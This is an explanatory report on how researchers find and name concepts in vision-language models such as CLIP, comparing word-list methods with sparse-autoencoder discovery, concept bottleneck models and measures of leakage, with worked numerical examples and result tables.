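# Discovering visual concepts without words or starting from named concepts: vision-language models and the gap between what is seen and what is said

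## What is a concept in a vision-language model, and what does naming it add?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. It can pick the caption that best fits a photograph, find similar pictures or, in newer systems, answer questions about the scene. The network turns each photograph into a long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers try to explain the model's behaviour by breaking that list down into concepts, which are properties such as "striped" or "asleep" that recur across many images. Some start with a set of words and measure how strongly each applies to an image. Others first look for recurring patterns in the numbers, then check whether any word fits. The two methods can give quite different accounts of the same model, because some words may have no matching pattern and vice versa.

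### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

The main example is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. All the vectors have the same length, so pictures and phrases become points in one space, and we can measure how close a picture is to a phrase.

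Training positions the points by comparing images with texts. Each step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (Radford and colleagues used 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image with every text. This gives N × N similarities, just over a billion for a batch of this size, of which only N belong to real pairs. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. In effect, the model learns to pick out which caption in the batch came with each image, and which image came with each caption.

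"Similarity" here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

The dot product x · t multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; ‖x‖ is the length of x. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the score is just the dot product. To score the word "dog" against a photo, one embeds both and takes the dot product of the embeddings. The score is informative when compared with the scores of other words or other photos, but it is not the probability that the photo contains a dog.

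The same arithmetic turns a list of class names into a classifier, which picks the name with the highest score for each image. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

Language shapes both CLIP's training task and the selection of its training images. The task is to match images with captions, which rewards the image encoder for recording whatever helps to tell one caption's picture from another's. It gives little reward for recording visual details that captions never reflect. To collect the images, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

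### Concepts as directions

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. According to the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), the most common definition is a notion that one can describe in words, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Other researchers define a concept as a meaningful region of an image. A second survey, *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), distinguishes textual concepts, such as "opacity" or "effusion" for pneumonia, from visual ones, which may have no explicit description in words.

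A concept is used here to mean a property that recurs across inputs and that an explanation treats as a unit, whether or not a word exists for it. Requiring a word would settle in advance how well words fit concepts. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned from video frames of an infant's surroundings and transcripts of the parents' speech. They found neurons for visual concepts that the parents had never mentioned, including "rug". This is a modest example because English has a word for the concept, even though the model's training text didn't include it.

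Methods that look for concepts in an embedding space usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space. An image with more of the concept has an embedding that reaches further along that direction. If this is right, the dot product of an embedding with the direction measures how much of the concept the embedding holds, and adding or subtracting a vector along the direction changes the amount. In CLIP, one can get a candidate direction from text alone. The method described in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) runs a set of captions for the concept through the text encoder, averages the embeddings and rescales the average to length one.

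Linearity has a convenient consequence for phrases, which *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) works out for CLIP. Suppose the embedding of "sleeping dog" is roughly the sum of a vector s for "sleeping" and a vector d for "dog". For any image x,

x · (s + d) = x · s + x · d

so the image's score for the phrase is the sum of its scores for the parts. The vectors s and d are "ideal words", and they need not coincide with the embeddings of the actual words.

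A space can also hold more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles to each other and only a few concepts are active in any one input. This is called superposition, and it is why a single entry of an embedding seldom means anything by itself.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes the assumption that concepts are directions as largely confirmed for language models. There is more room for doubt in vision, partly because people conflate three claims of different strength, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes. The weakest is that a flat boundary can separate, say, images of three objects from images of four, and many modern models pass this test. A stronger claim is that a consistent direction corresponds to the concept. The strongest is that one fixed vector turns "three" into "four" whatever else the image contains.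 Passing the boundary test does not guarantee the stronger claims, because a boundary can separate the two groups even if individual images have to move in quite different directions to cross it. This report therefore treats "concepts are directions" as a working hypothesis, and the methods built on it may fail if it is wrong.

### Words first or features first

Much of this research aims to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a set of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to k concept scores and f maps the scores to a prediction. For knee x-rays, they used ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is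 an artefact can correct that score, which changes the prediction. The correction changes the model's estimate of the knee but doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon altered the knee itself.

In that design, people choose the concepts and label training images with them. CLIP makes the labels unnecessary because it can score any word against any image. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is a very simple example of starting from words. It first maps the features of an ordinary image classifier into a text encoder's space. It takes a fixed list of the 20,000 most common English words, filters it, embeds each remaining word and computes the word's cosine similarity with the image's mapped features. The classifier then uses these scores as input.

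Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. This network rebuilds each embedding from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and any direction or unit that a method finds inside a model is called a feature, whether or not people would recognise it as a concept. They named the features only after training, giving each one the word whose embedding was closest to it. One feature was named "asleep", and the images that activated it most showed sleeping animals of different species.

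Their vocabulary was also a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words, so the two projects differ less in which words they use than in how they use them. A method that starts with words scores each word on the list, so it can't find anything the list has no word for. If the method finds features first, the list only determines what those features are called.

Rao and colleagues object to the words-first order because nothing guarantees that the encoder can detect the concepts on the list. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) makes the same objection to lists that people or language models write without reference to the encoder. An older result gives the objection some support. In work by Koh and colleagues, a simple linear predictor could only partly recover 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, from the internal layers of an ordinary bird classifier that had not been trained on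 them. It got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong on average, compared with about 3 per cent for the models they had trained on those attributes.

Naming a concept adds nothing to the computation in *Discover-then-Name*. The image passes through CLIP, the sparse autoencoder and a linear classifier without the vocabulary being used at any step, so replacing every name with a serial number would leave every prediction unchanged. The selection method in *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) can also work without names. It draws on a pool of discovered features and, in each round, adds the one that best explains where the classifier still falls short of a stronger black-box model.

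Names do help people control a model, though. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) builds concepts from cropped image regions, and a user who wants to remove "stone" from the classifier can type the word. The method then deletes every visual concept whose similarity to the word exceeds a threshold. But a name can misdescribe a feature, because choosing the nearest word on a list always returns a word, even if none fits. On these grounds, *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that discovery still depends on an outside vocabulary to name concepts, and that the names can be brittle or too generic.

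### Three senses of "language-agnostic"

Researchers sometimes describe features-first methods as free of language, or language-agnostic. The term can mean three things, none of them about handling many languages, and a method may satisfy one without the others.

"Without words" may mean that the encoder's training used no captions. The standard example is DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images with no text or metadata in the pipeline, partly because captions only approximate what an image contains. Words still indirectly influenced the training, because the pipeline selected images for their closeness to curated collections such as ImageNet-22k, which people had assembled by noun category.

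"Without words" may mean that the search for features used no vocabulary, even if the encoder was trained on text. A sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings fits this definition. Prasse and colleagues' method also fits when it divides images with a general segmentation model, but not when it uses a detector that needs text prompts, such as the names of bird parts.

Discovering a concept "without words" may also mean that nobody named the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) identifies features by index. For example, CLIP-24K/6909 is feature number 6,909 in a dictionary of 24,576 entries. It responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Stevens, Chao and colleagues call it a "Brazil" feature, but one could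 study and manipulate it using only its number.

Features can be discovered in CLIP without a vocabulary and left unnamed, but CLIP's encoder was still trained on captions, and the captions leave visible traces. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2, which was trained without captions, for a counterpart to CLIP's Brazil feature. The best candidate did respond to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. They had a similar result when they looked for a counterpart to a CLIP feature for accidents, which covers car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features specific to SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, that respond both to an object and to its printed name, although the search used no activations from the text encoder. The features specific to DINOv2 concerned depth, perspective and geometry.

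One weakness of these comparisons is that the encoders differ in their training images as well as in their use of captions. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP and a DINO (DINOv2's predecessor) with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes through the data, so that only the supervision differed. The two scored almost the same on ImageNet, at 65.8 and 66.4 per cent, but CLIP led by 74.7 to 54.1 per cent on telling car models apart. Image pairs that one model placed close together and the other far apart showed that CLIP grouped images by type of object and by any text in the picture, while DINO grouped them by colour and style. Ten million images is small by current standards, and the contrast might shrink or grow at full scale, but this is fairly direct evidence that captions change which images a model represents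 as similar.

### The abstraction gap

Words and visual patterns also divide up the world at different levels. *Single-Stream Multi-Level Alignment for Vision-Language Pretraining* (Khan, Kumar B G and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. The single word "throwing" describes a complex arrangement of a body, an arm and an object, while the whole phrase "bird walking on rocky ground" may describe one small patch of a picture.

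Here, "abstraction gap" means the mismatch between the levels at which words and visual features divide up the world. The term has no settled definition. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) uses it for the relative drop in a model's score when the model must write out a chain of causes and effects instead of a fluent answer. Other terms overlap with it. *Towards Visual Semantics* (2021) discusses the older "semantic gap" between visual perception and the classes of language, and *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes a "semiotic gap", based on the observation that words refer by convention and pictures by resemblance. The "modality gap" is a separate concept, which refers to CLIP's image and text embeddings occupying different regions of their shared space.

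An invented example shows how an abstract word can score well for reasons specific to that word. Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of hundreds, and a photo of a sleeping dog had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Every vector has length one, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

| Word | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity to the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
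| asleep | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| comfort | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.64 | 0.77 |

The photo scores 0.77 for "comfort", higher than for "asleep" and nearly as high as for "dog". "Comfort" consists of 0.6 of "dog", 0.48 of "asleep", and 0.64 along a third axis, which is the only part that the other two words do not supply. The photo has nothing along that axis, so its entire score for "comfort" comes from the dog and its being asleep. An image that lay wholly on the third axis, with no dog and no sleep in it, would score only 0.64 for "comfort", less than the photo does.

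The 0.77 is therefore not a sign that the model has registered comfort in addition to a sleeping dog. It is harder to say whether the score is wrong. A sleeping dog does look comfortable, so the word fits if comfort in a photograph means only visible signs like these. If it means something more, this photo's embedding does not contain it.

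## How do methods that start from a list of names work, and where do they fail?

Before CLIP, researchers who tested networks against lists of names needed example images for every name, which kept the lists short. CLIP removed that need, so the lists have grown to thousands of entries, and language models write many of them. It is much harder to know whether a score for "yellow legs" has anything to do with yellow legs than to get the score.

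### Names defined by example images

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests the individual units of an image classifier. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method marks the places where the unit's activation falls in its top 0.5 per cent. It then compares these places with the outlines of each concept, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together, so that a perfect match scores 1. The unit gets the name of the best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, so a unit can be named "lamp" even when its marked area and the lamps overlap only slightly.

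TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a direction instead of a unit. To test for stripes, a researcher collects striped images and a random set, runs both through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. For each photo of a zebra, TCAV then computes

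S = ∇h(a) · v

where a stands for the photo's activations and h(a) is the network's score for "zebra". S is positive if a small step along v would raise the zebra score, and the final result is the share of zebra photos for which this happens. This goes further than Network Dissection, because a network might encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras. But the vector is only as good as the example images. If most of the striped images happen to show fabric, v may point partly towards fabric.

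The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues built the names into the classifier. As Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe them, most such models combine two errors in training. One is the error in the predicted class, and the other is the average error over the k concepts:

L = −(1/k) Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | x)

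Here p(cⱼ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label for concept j in image x. This second error trains each score to match the concept it is named after, but few applications have the concept labels it needs. Newer methods mostly keep the two-stage design but get the concept labels, or scores that replace them, from a vision-language model.

### Where the words come from now

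Some lists still come from experts. The standard one comes with CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a dataset of 200 bird species, and has 112 attributes, including "hooked seabird beak" and "buff wing". Most fields have no comparable list, so in 2023 two groups used language models to generate lists.

Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, prompts a language model with the class names for features that would help identify each class. CLIP scores every suggested feature against every training image, and the method trains a concept layer to reproduce those scores. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from a few of these concepts. LaBo (Language in a Bottle), by Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, also starts from class names. It selects the generated descriptions that best distinguish the classes and passes CLIP's similarities directly to a linear layer.

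"Label-free" refers only to the concept labels. Both methods still need to know the classes, as Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *S²COPE*, so they are a poor fit for images that nobody has yet sorted by category.

Language models also generate phrases for things a camera can't record. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses" among the phrases these methods generated for birds and kept after filtering. CLIP will still score a photo against "loud, rasping voice", and the score may help the classifier, since captions that mention rasping voices probably come with pictures of crows. But a photo doesn't record sound, so an explanation that cites the bird's voice can't be right as it stands.

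Captions are another source, and they at least contain words that people have used about pictures. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) took the most frequent quarter of the verbs and nouns in captions of first-person videos, a total of 2,139 words. Captions can also mention things that aren't visible, so using them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

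One can also let the images choose the words. V2C-CBM (2025) starts from common words and uses unlabelled images to find the ones that CLIP matches to pictures most strongly. S²COPE has no initial list at all. A vision-language model that can write text, Qwen3-VL-8B, produces several descriptions of each unlabelled image. A separate, frozen CLIP model then scores each description c of an image x:

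R(c, x) = log [ exp(t · v(x)/τ) / Σ exp(t · v(x′)/τ) ]

Here t is the embedding of the description and v(x) is the embedding of the image. The sum runs over the images x′ in a batch of 1,300, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. A description scores well if it fits its own image better than it fits the others, so "a photo of an animal" scores poorly. The method pairs high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones and trains the generator to favor the high-scoring ones. After ten rounds, individual phrases from the generator's descriptions become the concept list.

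Xiang and colleagues found that the generator drifted towards generic phrases when they removed the comparison with other images, and began to describe background noise when they removed the reward for fitting the source image. Ten volunteers compared the trained generator's concepts with those of the untrained one on 39 images, and preferred the trained version 96 per cent of the time. This human check matters more than usual because CLIP both grades the descriptions during training and supplies the concept scores afterwards. If CLIP wrongly associates a phrase with some images, this loop cannot detect the error.

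### Making the words compete

The simplest method scores each word on the list separately. The sleeping-dog example showed the problem with this, since "comfort" got its high score entirely from the dog and its being asleep. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues published in 2024, instead chooses a few words that together account for the image.

It begins by embedding a large vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder, which gives a vector c for each word. After some preparatory rescaling, it looks for weights w that rebuild the image's embedding x as a sum of word vectors. It chooses the weights that minimise

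‖x − (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ)‖² + λ(w₁ + … + wₖ), with every w ≥ 0.

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total weight, with λ setting its strength. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so the explanation is a short list of words. The rule against negative weights prevents explanations such as "dog minus car plus 0.3 furniture", which might rebuild the vector well but would be hard to read.

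To see how this affects "comfort", take the photo's embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the same three words as before and a penalty λ of 0.2. Call the part of the embedding not yet explained the remainder. For a small increase in a word's weight, the squared error falls by twice the word's dot product with the remainder per unit of weight, while the penalty rises by 0.2 per unit. So increasing the weight lowers the sum of error and penalty only while that dot product exceeds 0.1.

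With only "dog" and "asleep" in use, this rule gives weights of 0.7 and 0.5 and leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.1, 0). The dot product of "comfort" with the remainder is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.108. This is just above the threshold, so "comfort" enters with a weight of about 0.02, while "dog" drops to about 0.69 and "asleep" to about 0.49. Adding "comfort" lowers the objective only from 0.2600 to 0.2598. Even this small weight is a result of the penalty. Without a penalty, "dog" at 0.8 and "asleep" at 0.6 rebuild the photo perfectly, and "comfort" gets a weight of zero.

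A word with high similarity can therefore receive almost no weight, which seems right for this photo. But the weights also depend on the rest of the vocabulary and on the penalty, as two variations on the example show.

| Word | Similarity to the photo | Weight at penalty 0.2 | Weight at penalty 0.2, without "asleep" on the list | Weight at penalty 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
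| asleep | 0.60 | 0.49 | (not on the list) | 0 |
| comfort | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

If the vocabulary lacks "asleep", the weight of "comfort" jumps from 0.02 to 0.39, because no other word can account for that part of the photo. At a penalty of 1.2, the threshold for adding a word rises from 0.1 to 0.6. "Asleep" has a dot product of exactly 0.6 with the photo, so it gets zero weight. "Comfort" overlaps with both the dog and its being asleep, and it still exceeds the threshold after the contribution of "dog" is subtracted. The photo and its embedding are the same in every column. A SpLiCE weight describes how to summarise an embedding with few words from a given vocabulary, so the weight of "comfort" can't by itself be read as the amount of comfort in the picture.

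### Preserving similarities instead of vectors

Peirone and colleagues criticize SpLiCE for trying to reconstruct image embeddings exactly from text embeddings, although CLIP places the two in different regions of the space. They also object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image, so nothing encourages it to describe similar images in similar terms. Their method, GRACE, learns one procedure for all images.

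GRACE first computes the cosine similarity between the image and every word. A small network takes the image's embedding and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each word, and GRACE multiplies the word's similarity by that number. This lets it reduce the influence of redundant words, such as synonyms. GRACE then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted sum of the word vectors. Finally, it applies a learned rotation (or reflection) to bring the sum closer to the image embeddings. A rotation leaves the angles between words unchanged, so it can't turn "dog" into a mixture of "dog" and "kennel".

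The training target is looser than SpLiCE's. Each rebuilt embedding should be closer to its own original than to any other image's original. And the similarities between rebuilt embeddings should match those between the originals, which GRACE enforces by minimising

‖Z̃Z̃ᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²

The rows of Z are the original embeddings in a batch, scaled to length one, and the rows of Z̃ are the rebuilt ones. If the original embeddings of two photos of sleeping animals have a similarity of 0.7, the rebuilt ones should also have a similarity of about 0.7, even if both vectors have changed. Other terms in the training objective favour using few words per image and giving similar weights to images of the same category. The term for similar weights needs category labels, such as ImageNet classes or the type of activity in a video.

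Peirone and colleagues tested the word weights on 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in respects such as location and main action. They used the two videos' word weights to estimate each pair's similarity. The estimates had an average rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.563 for GRACE and 0.509 for SpLiCE, a relative gain of 10.6 per cent. SpLiCE did better on the main objects, at 0.621 to 0.586. It also did better on average, at 0.447 to 0.415, when the test compared the rebuilt embeddings with captions instead of comparing the weights.

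GRACE's other headline gain is in how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original model's choices when it matches a query to one of five video clips. GRACE scored 77.9 per cent and SpLiCE 70.4, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. GRACE also did better on ImageNet, with 60.2 per cent against 51.3, but a score of 60 per cent means the words still fail to capture a good deal of CLIP's behaviour.

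Peirone and colleagues also tried replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map. The rebuilt embeddings then preserved slightly more of the model's choices (79.9 per cent), but the correlation between the word weights and human judgement fell from 0.510 to 0.483. With no map at all, the correlation rose to 0.539, but the embeddings preserved only 67.1 per cent of the model's choices. These figures come from a smaller vocabulary of 700 words. The word weights seem to agree less with human judgement as the method gets more freedom to match the model.

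Peirone and colleagues argue that a fixed vocabulary has an advantage over naming features afterwards, as *Discover-then-Name* does. A label added later may be ambiguous or too broad, whereas GRACE rebuilds the image from words chosen in advance, so each weight belongs to a known word.

This is true, but Peirone and colleagues' own results show the limits of the argument. The word with the highest average weight for ImageNet's rickshaws was "tokyo". For volcanoes, "chile" and "indonesia" ranked high. "Casio g", from the name of a watch brand, had a high weight for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues present these as biases that GRACE helped to expose, and they may be right. But it is equally possible that something in CLIP responds to digital displays and that "casio g" was the nearest entry on the list. In that case the label is unambiguous but wrong,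 and a person who named the feature after looking at the images might have done better. Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that a vocabulary may lack the concept an image needs, and they do not claim that the words they recover cause the model's behaviour.

### Do the scores track the named things?

When CLIP gives a photo of a California gull its highest score for the prompt "California gull, which has a grey back and wings", it may have recognised the grey wings, or it may have recognised the gull and ignored the rest of the prompt. To tell which, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, shuffled the descriptions so that each class name came with features of something else. They also tried removing the class names. The table gives the percentage of images CLIP classified correctly with each kind of prompt on three of their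 nine datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten everyday classes.

| Prompt | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 71.6 | 63.1 | 96.2 |
| Class name with descriptions from a language model | 75.0 | 63.5 | 96.6 |
| Class name with shuffled descriptions | 70.1 | 62.1 | 95.0 |
| Descriptions only | 22.1 | 5.3 | 70.7 |

For birds, adding correct descriptions to the bare name raises the score by 0.4 points, and adding wrong ones lowers it by 1 point, so the result depends almost entirely on the name. Zang and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the prompt succeeds for a reason unrelated to the concept it is supposed to test. On ImageNet, correct descriptions score 4.9 points higher than shuffled ones, so the descriptions have some effect there.

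The 5.3 per cent in the bottom row is well above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 200 species, but it is still very low. CLIP might not recognise the features, or the features might not single out a species, since plenty of birds have yellow legs. The experiment therefore shows that good results from prompts containing the class name are no evidence that CLIP recognises the features, but it doesn't show that CLIP can't recognise them.

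This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Menon and Vondrick got encouraging results with prompts that combined class names and descriptions. Yun and colleagues used attributes defined by bird experts, without the class names, and concluded that CLIP did not recognise fine-grained features. Zang and colleagues suspect that the class names in the first study made CLIP look better at this than it is, and that stiff expert phrases in the second, such as "crested head pattern", may have made it look worse.

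Even when the prompt omits the class name, a model can recognise the class from the image and infer its attributes. Adult California gulls nearly always have yellow legs in ordinary photographs, so a model that inferred leg colour from the species would give the same answer as one that saw the legs. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues built the SUB benchmark (2025) to distinguish these cases. It has 38,400 synthetic images based on 33 bird species and 45 attributes, each showing a species with one attribute changed, such as wing colour. A model that infers wing colour from the species will tend to give the original colour instead of the new one. The researchers found that concept bottleneck models could not reliably identify the correct attributes in these images. Some errors may arise because the synthetic images differ from the photographs the models learned from, but the shuffled-prompt results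 also give reason to expect that models infer attributes from species.

Debole and colleagues ran the broadest test, using three datasets in which the correct concept labels are known. Shapes3D contains computer renderings of simple objects, and the task is to say whether an image contains a red pill shape. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "bangs" and "wearing necktie", and the task is to predict gender. CUB is the bird dataset. For each dataset, every method received the same list of concepts, drawn from the dataset's labels, so the study tests the scoring but not the effect of badly chosen words.

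Debole and colleagues first compared labels from three vision-language models with the human ones. On birds, Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text prompts, had a precision of 97 per cent (the share of concepts it marked as present that really were) and a recall of 90 per cent (the share of present concepts that it found). CLIP reached only 53 and 58 per cent, even though they had used some of the correct labels to set its thresholds. On CelebA the best model, a small version of the chatbot-like LLaVA, reached 69 and 67 per cent. On Shapes3D all three did badly, with CLIP at 32 and 30 per cent. The models had probably learned what a red floor or a cube is. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data, which would mean that the same word can work in one collection of images and fail in another.

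They then trained complete bottleneck models and measured class F1 and concept AUC. Class F1 combines precision and recall on the final task, with 1 as a perfect score. Concept AUC is the chance that an image with a concept scores higher on that concept than an image without it, averaged over the concepts. The last method in the table, VLG-CBM, uses labels from Grounding DINO.

| Method | Shapes3D: class F1 / concept AUC | CelebA: class F1 / concept AUC | CUB: class F1 / concept AUC |
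|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Label-free CBM nearly matches the human-labelled model at finding red pills, but its concept scores are far worse. On CelebA, all three automatic methods predict gender better than the human-labelled model but do much worse on the concepts meant to explain the prediction. Good final predictions are therefore very weak evidence that a model's concepts are right.

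Most of these AUC values are well below 0.5, which is odd because a score unrelated to its concept should have an AUC of about 0.5. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to poor annotations, but noise alone would pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. Taken literally, an AUC of 0.25 means that the scores tend to rank images without the concept above images with it, so I would be cautious about the exact numbers. The large gap between human and automatic labels is easier to trust, because precision and recall differ in the same direction on CelebA and Shapes3D.

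### Leakage

A classifier can do so well with such bad concepts partly because of leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept itself doesn't contain. In the red pill task, knowing that a picture has a green floor tells you nothing about whether it contains a red pill. But the score for "green floor" is a number with many decimal places, computed from an embedding of the whole image. If it tends to be slightly higher when a red pill is present, the final layer can learn to use the difference. The explanation will then list "green floor" as a reason for predicting a red pill.

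To measure this, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one simple classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is

gap(ℓ) = F1 from the model's scores − F1 from the true labels

A positive gap means that the scores contain more information about the class than the concepts could. They repeat this for every ℓ, set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps, and divide the average by its largest possible value. The result ranges from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (maximum leakage).

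On Shapes3D, LaBo had a leakage score of 0.81 and Label-free CBM 0.64, against 0.18 for the model with human labels. This fits the table, in which Label-free CBM found the red pills without getting the colours and shapes right. On CelebA, VLG-CBM scored 0.92. The model with human labels also leaked there, scoring 0.41, about the same as LaBo, and much of its leakage came through "big lips" and "bald".

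On CUB, all the automatic methods scored 0.02 or less for leakage, but these low scores are probably not evidence of good concepts. A model that predicts the class badly can hardly beat the true labels, so it will show little leakage on this measure however good or bad its concepts are. LaBo's class F1 on birds, for example, was only 0.27. Debole and colleagues make the same point, and across their trained models, better class predictions went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.64).

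A concept's score can also carry information about other concepts. In the CelebA model trained on LLaVA's labels, the scores for "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most entangled in this way. Someone who corrects the "goatee" score by hand may therefore also change information about other concepts.

Longer lists can make leakage worse. The original Label-free CBM used 370 concepts for birds and the original LaBo used at least 2,000, compared with 112 in this study, and their reported classification results were better. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger list improves accuracy partly by leaking more information about the class, whether or not the individual concepts are meaningful.

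### Filtering, grounding and expert labels

Better filtering deals with the worst entries on a list. Zang and colleagues begin with three million captioned images, pick out the objects that the captions mention and ask a language model for visual features of each. For every candidate feature they then have two pieces of information per image: how similar CLIP finds the image and the feature, and whether the language model considers the feature relevant to the object in the caption. They keep features for which the two agree, measured by mutual information:

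I(c) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here x is CLIP's similarity and y is the language model's yes or no. If the two are unrelated, the sum is zero. A phrase like "popular among kids" gets a low sum because CLIP's score for it isn't reliably higher for the objects it is meant to describe than for other objects.

Human raters judged 86 per cent of the resulting concepts to be visual, compared with 67 per cent of LaBo's. In another test, raters looked at correctly classified bird photos and said whether the concepts that most influenced the prediction described the bird. Filtering the language model's suggestions, rather than selecting from them at random, raised the share that did from 24 to 67 per cent, but about a third of the influential concepts still didn't fit the picture.

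Zang and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the last layer of CLIP so that its concept scores better match the concepts the language model associates with each class. This raised the ratings again, but it changes the model, so the improved scores no longer describe the original CLIP. It also trains the scores towards what a species usually looks like, a tendency that SUB was designed to detect.

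For some concepts, the scores work well without human labels. Xiang and colleagues applied their generator to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions and can mislead a classifier. It produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without any prompting about patches. Filtering with these concepts identified images containing patches with 95.5 per cent precision and 83.4 per cent recall, though the researchers used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. Removing the flagged images and retraining the classifier reduced how often an added patch made it miss a malignant lesion, from 74.9 to 59.9 per cent. A bright round sticker is easier to detect than the shape of a beak, and list-based methods may be reliable mostly for such conspicuous objects.

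Grounding methods locate each concept in the image as well as scoring how well it matches, so they depend on a detector that can find it. VLG-CBM, by Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), uses Grounding DINO to draw a box around each concept and discards low-quality detections. It can also train on the cut-out regions, so that the concept depends less on its background. On birds, its concept AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the two methods that rely on CLIP's similarities. On CelebA and Shapes3D, where the detector's labels were poor, it had the lowest concept AUC of the methods compared.

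Peirone and colleagues tested grounding in another way by applying GRACE to a model whose embeddings of small image patches also align with text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GRACE scored 0.48 for locating concepts in the right part of a scene, compared with 0.40 for an earlier method based on a sparse autoencoder.

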